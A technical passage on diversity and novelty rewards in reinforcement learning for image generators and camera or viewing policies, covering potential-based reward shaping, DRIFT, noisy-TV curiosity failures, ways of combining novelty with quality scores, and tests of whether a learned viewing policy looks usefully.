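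Later work largely accepted the criticism. *VideoSAGE* (2024) agrees about F1 but objects that the rank measure Otani and colleagues used doesn't approach 1 even for perfect predictions. *Performance over Random* (Apostolidis, Adamantidou and colleagues, 2020) tested five methods on 50 random splits of the data, then proposed a new evaluation protocol. *TRIMMER* (2026) and *Uncertainty-Aware and Decoder-Aligned Learning for Video Summarization* (2026) report rank correlations instead of F1.

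F1 is still used, and it can separate a strong method from chance. *Early Exit and Multi Stage Knowledge Distillation in VLMs for Video Summarization* (2025) lists a method that scores 55.0% on SumMe and 63.4% on TVSum, compared with 41.0% and 57.0% for random summaries. The differences in Zhou and colleagues' ablation are much smaller than those gaps, so they are weak evidence about whether rewarding diversity improves a summary.

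### When does a bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

A designer may want a bonus that helps training without changing what the policy finally learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus has this property if it takes the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before an action, s′ is the state after it, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus of any other form may change the best policy, unless there are further assumptions about the environment. According to the survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the usual rewards for novelty may not have the required form.

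The proof relies on cancellation. Over an episode of N steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted total is

γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The policy can't control the first state. The original theorem covers tasks that never end or that always end in the same absorbing state, where the last potential can't affect the choice of policy. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) explain in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that in other finite episodes the policy can affect its last state, so the bonus can change which policy is best. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode. *AutoPhoto*'s reward for a change in score has the same form apart from the discount, with the score as the potential. Its last potential is the score of the final photograph, so setting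 it to zero would remove the main reason to find a good view.

To see the effect on mode collapse in the toy room, suppose that the camera starts at the mirror, can reach any view in one move, and collects the score of its chosen view on each of fifteen steps. The potential is 2 points for each different view seen so far, including the starting view, and there is no discount.

| Tour | Scores | Bonus, last potential kept | Total | Bonus, last potential set to zero | Total |
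|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror throughout | 135 | 0 | 135 | −2 | 133 |
| One step each at window and fireplace, the rest at the mirror | 133 | 4 | 137 | −2 | 131 |

A more varied tour is best if the last potential is kept, though the camera still spends thirteen steps at the mirror. Setting the last potential to zero cancels all the reward the camera gained from variety, so it does best by never leaving the mirror. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't help when the best policy is itself collapsed.

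Such a bonus can still affect the course of training. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several learning methods, the bonus produces the same updates as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. This could help a camera that would otherwise settle on a poor view before finding a good one. If the window and the fireplace tie for the best score, the bonus could also influence which one the camera learns to show, but it gives no lasting reason to show both.

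In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes and colleagues convert most novelty rewards into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. The conversion in effect subtracts all the collected novelty reward at the last step. In two small grid worlds, it kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. This is useful if novelty is only a way to find the goal, but it removes the incentive for variety if the designer wants a varied result.

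### Why DRIFT changes the optimum

DRIFT uses the form from Ng and colleagues' theorem. An image generator of the kind it trains starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. The potential of a picture is its diversity d, the mean squared distance between its features and those of the other pictures made for the same request. The features come from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgements of visual similarity. Liu and colleagues assume that the starting noise has a diversity of zero, so the bonus over T steps adds up to

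γᵀ d(final picture)

Liu and colleagues conclude that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But they don't set the last potential to zero, so the bonus simply rewards a final picture that differs from the others. Their proof doesn't treat the last step separately, which is where the problem arises. If they had set the potential to zero there, every picture would have received the same total bonus of zero, and because DRIFT rewards only complete runs, the bonus would have had no effect. The bonus therefore works because it can change which policy is best, contrary to their conclusion.

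DRIFT limits its diversity bonus to a range from 0 to σ because the generator may exploit it. Noisy or low-quality pictures can lie far from all the others in feature space and so earn a large bonus. In tests, a very small σ made diversity fall quickly because too many pictures reached the limit. Training was steadier with σ = 1 than with σ = 2, but σ had less effect on final performance. These results support using the limit to stabilise training, but they are weak evidence that exploitation would have been severe without it.

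The table compares DRIFT with GRPO, which has no diversity bonus. Both methods train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preference scorer PickScore. The last column gives the share of the diversity lost under GRPO that DRIFT kept.

| Measure of diversity | Before training | GRPO | DRIFT | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim distance | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.570 | 52% |
| CLIP distance | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.143 | 20% |
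| Vendi score | 79.0 | 36.9 | 44.9 | 19% |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.199 | 0.297 | 12% |

DRIFT does better than GRPO on four measures of diversity, and also better than GARDO in the same setting. One of the four is DreamSim distance, which DRIFT rewards. CLIP distance uses features from a different network, the Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a set contains, and recall measures how much of the original generator's range remains. The improvement is by far the largest on DreamSim distance. Part of it may be specific to DreamSim, although the four measures have different scales and need not change by the same proportion.

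The full method also adds noise to the text request and trains on groups of similar pictures. The table apparently shows the bonus without these two changes, because its gains over GRPO are the same as those Liu and colleagues report for the bonus alone. With all three parts, the reported gain in DreamSim distance rises from 50% to 84%. All four measures in the table improved, so the bonus improves more than the measure it rewards.

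More surprisingly, the version in the table also reached a higher normalised PickScore than GRPO (0.919 compared with 0.593). Greater variety may have helped training find pictures that score well. But PickScore was the training reward, so the higher score doesn't show that people would like the pictures more.

### Noise that never becomes familiar

Another way to reward novelty is to train a second network to predict what the agent will observe next. The agent's bonus is the prediction error:

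bonus = ‖predicted features − observed features‖²

Familiar places become predictable, so the bonus falls and the agent has an incentive to go elsewhere. This fails when part of the world is random, because experience cannot make the next observation there predictable.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested curiosity-driven agents in a maze containing a television, and gave them an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning with both kinds of image features tested, but in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

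*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy-TV problem to 1991. The first proposed remedy was to reward a fall in prediction error rather than the error itself, since the error on pure noise never falls. Another is to reward the agent for going to places it has rarely visited. This worked in small grid worlds, but counting visits is impractical when almost every observation is new. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) proposes image features that make successive frames as similar as possible. The random pictures on a television should then have nearly the same features and become easy to predict.

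Camera noise can cause the same problem without a television, because any diversity reward based on pixels can count noise in a dark corner as variety. Suppose two frames of the same blank wall contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 40 grey levels. Their mean squared difference is 2 × 40², or 3,200. Two clean views of unrelated scenes differ by the same amount if they have equal average brightness, a standard deviation of 40 and no correlation, so the two pairs count as equally varied by this measure.

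Comparing camera poses instead of pictures avoids the problem, because a motionless camera has the same pose however much the picture flickers. But different poses can show much the same thing. A camera can photograph a long blank wall from ten positions, and all ten will count as new. Features trained for image recognition or human similarity judgements may ignore the noise, but they may still change with camera tilt or exposure.

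A policy can also get most of a diversity reward, such as RL-ScanIQA's coverage reward, by choosing where to look at random. Once a policy is that varied, the reward gives it little further guidance.

### Adding, multiplying or setting a threshold

A designer has to combine the diversity reward with the score. The table compares four ways to do this for a camera that has already photographed the window. The scores and novelty values are invented and run from 0 to 1. In the last column, novelty adds to the reward only if the score is at least 0.7.

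| Next picture | Score | Novelty | Score + novelty | Score × novelty | Score × (1 + novelty) | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window again | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.9 |
| Fireplace | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.4 |
| Television static | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Mirror | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.63 | 1.53 | 1.6 |

The plain sum ranks the static above a second picture of the window. A novelty weight below 0.78 would reverse the order, but a suitable weight depends on the scale of both rewards. DRIFT handles this by standardising quality and diversity separately within each group of pictures before adding them. As in ordinary GRPO, a tiny difference in quality can then have a large effect on the sum.

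The simple product also gives the static a higher reward, because a picture with almost no novelty gets almost no reward, however good it is. That suits tasks where repeats are worthless. Multiplying the score by 1 + novelty is gentler on repeats. As long as scores are not negative, novelty can at most double the reward, so a picture with a very low score can't gain much from being unusual.

A threshold stops static from earning the novelty bonus, but it makes the reward jump at an arbitrary point. A picture with a novelty of 1 would earn 1.7 if it scored exactly 0.7, more than anything in the table, but only 0.69 if it scored 0.69. GARDO applies its diversity factor only to above-average samples, so its threshold moves with the group. Even in a group of poor pictures, some will be above average and can earn more for being unusual.

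GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, which they tested on language models, also uses a threshold on predicted quality. Rarity can't make up for falling below the threshold, but differences in predicted quality among the answers that pass have no effect.

All four formulas in the table rank the mirror first because its score is too high and it is very novel. Overrating and novelty often occur together, since a picture unlike the others may also be unlike the photographs used to train the scorer. A diversity reward can therefore lead a policy towards views that the scorer overrates.

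### When is variety worth a loss of quality?

Variety is useful when people will choose from several pictures and the designer doesn't know their tastes. Suppose a camera offers four pictures of equal average appeal, and that a given person's liking for each has a standard deviation of 1. If the likings have a correlation of c, the person's favourite will on average exceed the mean of the four by

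1.03 × √(1 − c)

if the likings are normally distributed. For four near-copies with c = 0.9, this is 0.33. For four varied pictures with c = 0.2, it is 0.92. The varied set is therefore better for the person choosing unless variety lowers the average appeal by more than about 0.6. If the camera delivers only one picture, there is nothing to choose from, and variety between runs brings this person no benefit. Liu and colleagues likewise say that DRIFT is mainly for tasks with several valid outputs.

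When a policy rates a whole panorama, variety helps it avoid redundant views, but the gain can be small. Suppose damage appears in two of 32 viewports and the policy picks seven at random. It misses the damage 64% of the time if it can repeat viewports and 60% of the time if it can't. If the damage appears in eight viewports, the figures are 13% and 10%. To find a small defect more reliably, the policy needs information about where the defect is likely to be, and with that information it may do better by looking at the same area several times.

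## How can one tell whether a learned viewing policy is looking usefully?

A policy can earn a high reward and choose varied views without looking where it should. The table lists six tests, ordered roughly by the resources they require. Each can miss failures that another would detect.

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with random, fixed and centre-first viewing | A policy no better than a simple rule | Errors in the measure used for the comparison |
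| Measure the entropy of views within and across images | Collapse onto one path or one set of paths | Whether the views are useful |
| Give the chosen views to a scorer kept out of training | Views that only the training scorer overrates | Errors the scorers share, and anything left out of view |
| Swap views or paths between images | Views that don't affect the prediction, and paths that needn't suit the image | Scorer errors that remain after the swap |
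| Move a known defect | A policy that ignores or avoids damage | Kinds of damage that nobody inserted |
| Ask people | Pictures people dislike and ratings they disagree with | Anything the people don't see |

### Is the policy better than a simple rule?

In *CanViT*, Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026) compared learned viewing with several hand-written rules. The CanViT network receives small views of a scene, zoomed in or out, and combines them in a memory that covers the whole scene. They trained the network on random views and then froze it, so the policies differed only in the views they selected. The task was to label every pixel with the kind of object or surface it belongs to. Performance is the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true areas, averaged over all classes and given as a percentage.

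Every policy in the table below starts with a low-resolution view of the whole scene, which alone gives 39.6%. The learned policies then choose each view from 512 candidates, each half or a quarter as wide as the scene. Their reward is the relative fall in labelling error:

reward = (error before the view − error after it) / error before the view

Berreby and colleagues trained one set of policies by REINFORCE and another by Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the reward for each candidate. Both maximised only the next reward. The coarse-to-fine rule visits the four quarters of the scene in random order, while its uncertainty-guided version starts with the quarter where the predicted labels are least certain.

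| Policy | 1 more view | 2 more | 3 more | 4 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene again each time | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 40.9 |
| Random views | 41.2 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Coarse-to-fine | 41.34 | 42.52 | 43.60 | 44.69 |
| Coarse-to-fine, most uncertain first | 42.23 | 43.29 | 44.05 | 44.65 |
| REINFORCE | 42.58 | 43.75 | 44.27 | 44.66 |
| Q-learning | 42.71 | 43.95 | 44.59 | 44.89 |

The figures for the learned policies are means over eight training runs, taken at the end of training. Berreby and colleagues also report the best stage of each run, but they chose it on the same images they used to measure performance. Using the best stage instead of the end of training changes the figures by at most 0.11 points.

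Q-learning beats plain coarse-to-fine viewing by 1.37, 1.43, 0.99 and 0.20 points as the number of views grows. REINFORCE no longer leads after four views, when the coarse-to-fine rule has covered the whole scene at twice the original resolution. Q-learning does almost as well with three views as the rule does with four, so learning where to look saves about one view. The uncertainty-guided rule, which needs no reinforcement learning, achieves about two thirds of Q-learning's advantage at the first view and half at the second.

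The measured benefit of a learned policy depends heavily on the baseline. Processing the same whole-scene view twice raises performance from 39.6% to 41.1%, so most of the gain from a second view needs no new information. Random viewing without the opening view of the whole scene reaches only 36.3% after the same total number of views. Q-learning scores 8.6 points above that baseline, and 6.7 of those points come from the fixed opening view.

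Better perception improved results on this task more than better choices of where to look. The best earlier glimpse model reached 27.6%, while CanViT reaches at least 38.5% from a single view. Berreby and colleagues point out that, with perfect perception and memory, any policy would do equally well after enough views of a static scene. Learning where to look may help more when the answer depends on one small defect than when the task is to label a whole scene, where every region matters.

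### Replacing the path after training

A quicker version of the comparison keeps the trained network and replaces only its viewing path. *EVA* does this with 12 glimpses of small pictures from ten classes. The table gives classification accuracy for EVA and for a version of the glimpse model by Mnih and colleagues.

| Views | EVA (%) | Mnih and colleagues' model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the policy | 79.8 | 61.6 |
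| Same places in shuffled order | 71.3 | 61.3 |
| Random places | 70.5 | 43.5 |
| Centre every time | 57.6 | 45.1 |
| One corner every time | 19.6 | 12.8 |

Both policies beat all the replacements. However, each network was trained on the views its own policy chose, so it is at a disadvantage on unfamiliar paths. Visiting the same places in a different order lowers EVA's score by 8.5 points, nearly as much as visiting random places does. *EVA* concludes that the order of its views is meaningful. That may be true, but the drop could also occur because the network has only adapted to one order. CanViT avoids this problem because it was trained on random views. A designer with a network like EVA could retrain it on random views before making the comparison.

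### What entropy can and can't show

The second test uses the earlier split of entropy into variety within each image and dependence on the image. Suppose a policy chooses one of 32 viewports, and damage is equally likely to be in any of them. The entropies are in bits.

| Policy | Entropy within each image | Entropy over all images | Dependence on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same viewport | 0 | 0 | 0 |
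| Random | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Always the damaged viewport | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always the viewport opposite the damage | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At test time, the learned policies in CanViT always take the candidate with the highest score, so they have no entropy within each image, yet they do well. High dependence isn't necessarily good, because a policy that avoids damage can show as much dependence as one that finds it.

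The estimate also needs many runs per panorama. With only 15, a random policy would appear to have about 3.5 bits of entropy within each image instead of 5, because 15 choices can't cover 32 viewports evenly. The entropy of all the choices across 100 panoramas would be close to 5 bits, and the 1.5-bit difference would make the policy seem to depend on the image when it doesn't. An engineer can estimate this error by randomly reassigning the runs to images and repeating the calculation.

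### A policy that is merely indifferent

Besides hacking the reward or collapsing, a policy can fail by staying close to random because the reward barely favors one view over another. Sahni and Isbell (2021), in *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, observed this in two simulated worlds where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving enemies. One policy moved the agent, and another moved the small window through which the agent saw the world. In the more complex world, PhysEnv, the window showed one sixteenth of the scene, and a memory network predicted the rest.

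Sahni and Isbell trained one window policy on the task reward and another on surprise, the squared error between the memory's prediction and what the window showed. Both also received an entropy bonus. They derived the surprise reward from mutual information but mixed two ways of writing it, so the policy does not maximise mutual information exactly. The table gives the memory's error per pixel in reconstructing the full scene.

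| Window policy | Simple grid world | PhysEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for surprise | 0.0056 | 0.0521 |
| Random | 0.0077 | 0.0614 |
| Rewarded by the task | 0.0083 | 0.0826 |
| Follows the agent | 0.0194 | 0.1186 |

The policy trained on the task reward led to worse reconstructions than random viewing in both worlds. It was also visibly more random than the policy trained on surprise, although both were trained with an entropy bonus of weight 0.001. A check for high entropy alone would miss this failure. Sahni and Isbell suggest that the task reward gave no clear signal about where to look.

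The scale of the rewards could also explain part of the difference. Even when the entropy bonus has a weight of 0.001, the optimal policy favors the better of two views by odds of just 1.1 to 1 if their rewards differ by 0.0001. A policy may therefore appear to choose views almost at random because the designer set the bonus too high relative to the rewards.

The window that follows the agent shows the opposite limitation of entropy. Its path depends entirely on the scene, so it would score well on the measure of dependence, but it gave the worst reconstructions. It rarely showed the memory network the enemies or the goal.

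Poor reconstruction didn't always hurt task performance. In the grid world, agents did about equally well with every window policy, probably because the world was small and the enemies moved simply. In PhysEnv, the agent with the surprise-trained window did best among those with a limited view. A policy that doesn't favor useful views is therefore a problem only where the choice of view affects the result.

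### Swapping views between images

A held-out scorer may expose the mirror in the toy room, but not a policy that leaves damage out of view. Swapping views between images can show more about how the prediction depends on the views.

Suppose people rate one panorama 8 and another 4, and the assessor predicts both correctly. An engineer can keep the first panorama's global features but replace its seven views with the second's. If the prediction stays at 8 and the same happens with many other pairs, the assessor is largely ignoring the views.

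The engineer can also swap only the paths, so that the assessor receives views of the first panorama in the directions the policy chose for the second. If predictions remain equally accurate over many swaps, the path doesn't need to depend on the image. Swapping paths from Fan and colleagues' generator would not affect accuracy, because the generator never receives the image. If the prediction falls from 8 towards 4 although every view is clean, the path itself may be signalling poor quality. The swap would therefore expose the policy described earlier that looks at the sky whenever an image is bad.

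When views are swapped between images, a change in the prediction is harder to interpret than no change, because it may come from the unfamiliar combination of one scene's global features with another scene's views. Swapping between a clean and a damaged copy of the same scene reduces this problem. Shuffling the order of views within an image, as in *EVA*, tests the effect of view order instead, because every view stays with its own image.

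### Moving a known defect

An engineer can test whether a policy follows damage by blurring one small area of a clean panorama, then making copies with the blur in other places. The content and severity of the damage should stay as similar as possible across the copies, so that only its position changes.

If a policy chooses seven different viewports out of 32 without regard to the damage, it will include the damaged one 22% of the time on average. Testing 20 panoramas with four random damage positions in each gives 80 tests and about 17.5 expected hits, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 if the tests are independent. Thirty hits would be good evidence that the policy follows the damage, and five would suggest that it avoids the damage. About 17 would fit either a policy that ignores the damage or one with a fixed path, and the entropy test can separate these.

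Neighbouring viewports overlap, so the real chance level will usually be higher than 22%. The engineer can measure it by running random paths on the same images. The policy also needs a way to detect the damage. RL-ScanIQA's policy starts with features of the whole image, but a policy without them can respond only after one of its views includes a clue. A policy that follows artificial blur may still miss natural damage, or may be responding to the edge of the edited area.

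### How good could a path be?

Random viewing provides a low standard, but a designer may also want to know how much room there is for improvement. Harvey, Teng and Wood (2019), in *Near-Optimal Glimpse Sequences for Improved Hard Attention Neural Network Training*, calculate a sequence of glimpses that should quickly reduce uncertainty about an image's class. At each step they choose the location with the lowest value of

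average of H(class | glimpses so far, glimpse at this location)

The average covers different ways the unseen parts of the image might look. For example, suppose a panorama is equally likely to be clean or damaged, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Viewing the ground never shows the damage, so the full bit remains. Viewing the sky would reveal the damage in half of the damaged panoramas, which leaves 0.69 bits on average, so the method chooses the sky.

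Harvey and colleagues search 1.5 million generated images for ones that match the glimpses taken so far. For every possible next location, they cut the corresponding patch from each matching image and use a classifier trained on partial views to estimate the remaining uncertainty. For faces, they evaluate 2,500 locations on 200 sampled images, so each step takes 500,000 classifier evaluations. Making 600 sequences for one facial attribute took ten GPU-days, or about 24 GPU-minutes per sequence.

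These sequences are only near-optimal, because the method chooses one glimpse at a time and relies on an approximate classifier and approximate images. The method also reduces the classifier's uncertainty but not necessarily its error, since a classifier can be confidently wrong. For rating panoramas, a designer could replace the entropy of the class with the variance of the predicted rating, but would need a good model of what unseen viewports might contain.

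Harvey and colleagues used the sequences to help train glimpse policies. On faces, the policy trained only by REINFORCE looked almost uniformly across the image after its first glimpse, while the policy trained with near-optimal examples concentrated on the facial features. Both always started at a single location, as expected before seeing anything, so an entropy test should leave out the first glimpse.

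Viewing paths that look sensible on a heatmap are weak evidence of better predictions. The policy with the better-looking paths was only slightly more accurate, averaging 87.1% over 40 attributes compared with 86.7%. Its main advantage was that it trained in 3,500 steps instead of 24,000. On pictures of 200 bird species, the policy trained with near-optimal examples learned faster but finished slightly behind, at 55.4% compared with 56.3%.

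### Does useful viewing have to look human?

Harvey and colleagues also trained a policy on hand-written paths that visited the bird's beak, eye, forehead, belly and feet. This order seems sensible to a person, but the policy reached only 52.0%, which shows that a plausible path can be a poor one to learn from. The result doesn't show that human viewing is bad for recognising birds, because the examples covered 1,000 of the 5,120 training images and came from a rule, not recorded gaze.

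Researchers often compare a model's viewing path with recorded human gaze, but a close match doesn't by itself show that the model is looking usefully. People tend to look near the centre of a picture, and *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (2026) found that a policy that always looks there scores high on common measures of similarity to human gaze. Yet restricting EVA to the centre lowered its accuracy from 79.8% to 57.6%.

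*EVA* uses a score that subtracts what a model would get by always looking at the center, then adds a bonus of at most 0.1 for human-like movement. The table shows this score for several models. Higher values mean closer agreement with people.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 79.8 | 0.064 |
| EVA with a pretrained image network | 76.1 | 0.080 |
| Saccader | 77.8 | −0.001 |
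| MRAM with two image scales | 58.2 | 0.057 |
| EVA without its convolutional image network | 62.4 | 0.057 |

Saccader is nearly as accurate as EVA but has almost no measured agreement with people. MRAM is much less accurate than EVA, though its agreement with people is almost as high. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the viewing policy, because the models process images differently. For example, Saccader analyses the whole picture before selecting patches. All the results also come from one random seed.

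EVA without its image network is closer to people than the full model on all four underlying measures of gaze agreement, but the full model has the better combined score, so the movement term must have reversed the order. Because that term can add more than the total score of any model in the table, a small difference in the total is weak evidence of whether a model looks at the same places as people.

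A viewing policy doesn't have to look where people look to be useful. CanViT gets good results by visiting the quarters of a scene in random order, and a quality inspector may need to check dull areas that most viewers ignore. Human viewing paths matter more when the goal is to predict the opinions of people who saw only part of a panorama.

### Asking people the right question

The most direct test of a camera or cropping policy is to ask people whether they prefer its pictures to those produced by a simple rule and by the same policy before reinforcement learning. For a cropping policy, people can also compare the crops with the uncropped originals.

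To test a policy that assesses panoramas, an engineer could ask one group of people to rate a panorama from the seven views the policy chose and another to rate it after exploring freely. In the earlier example with damage in a quarter of the viewports, the first group would give about 8 if the policy avoided the sky, while the second would give about 6.5. Ratings from a third group given random views would show whether the policy chose better than chance.

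This comparison tests the views without relying on the assessor, but it needs many ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 on one panorama requires about 63 people in each group. Testing many panoramas with fewer people on each would give a better estimate of the policy's overall performance, but might miss a serious failure on a few panoramas.
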